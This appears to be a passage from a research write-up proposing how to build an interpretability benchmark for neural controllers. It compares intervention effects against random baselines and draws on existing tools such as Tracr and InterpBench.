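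A benchmark can score interventions separately. For a sensor bias, it can divide the measured shift in p by the predicted shift. A result near 1 supports the method's choice, and a result near 0 counts against it unless the run was too short. The designer should compare this result with the effect of random directions of the same size. Allchin made this comparison for an agent whose task was to end on a particular sequence. Editing the decoded state changed the agent's choice as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, while random edits did so in 4% to 7%. In two of the five runs, the decoded direction was no better than a random one, even though the probe could decode the state.

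### Building on existing benchmarks

A brief search found no benchmark of trained controllers with known and tested controlled variables, but it could easily have missed one. Allchin's suite comes closest in method, since it has a known state, a calculated optimum, probes on random play and an intervention. But its agents' task is to finish in the right state, not to hold a quantity steady against disturbances, so it has no control ratio to vary. Ger and Barak's networks do hold a quantity steady, but the study was about learning and wasn't designed to compare methods of interpretation.

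Interpretability researchers have built benchmarks with known answers for other kinds of computation. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, so the user knows from the program what each part of the network does. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of small transformers trained to carry out their tasks through a structure chosen in advance. Because they are trained, their weights are more like those of an ordinary network. The networks in both cases compute an answer from a fixed input. Their outputs do not change what they receive next, so feedback does not hold anything in them steady.

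The same approach would work for a control loop. A designer could write the weights of an integrating controller by hand, so that one unit is known to hold the error and another the action. Mixing these signals, along with some irrelevant ones, across a few hundred units would stop a method from succeeding just by inspecting units one at a time. The controller should pass the disturbance test almost automatically, so any failure would point to a mistake in the benchmark's code.

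Networks with handwritten weights lack many of the complications of trained networks, so the benchmark also needs networks that learned to control. As a compromise, Allchin's method adds a second training objective, to predict the true state. In seven agents trained this way, editing the decoded state changed the agent's choice as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. A benchmark designer could use this method to make a network encode p and then confirm that the network uses it. Such a network may encode p more clearly than one trained only to control, so a method that succeeds on it could fail on an ordinary controller.
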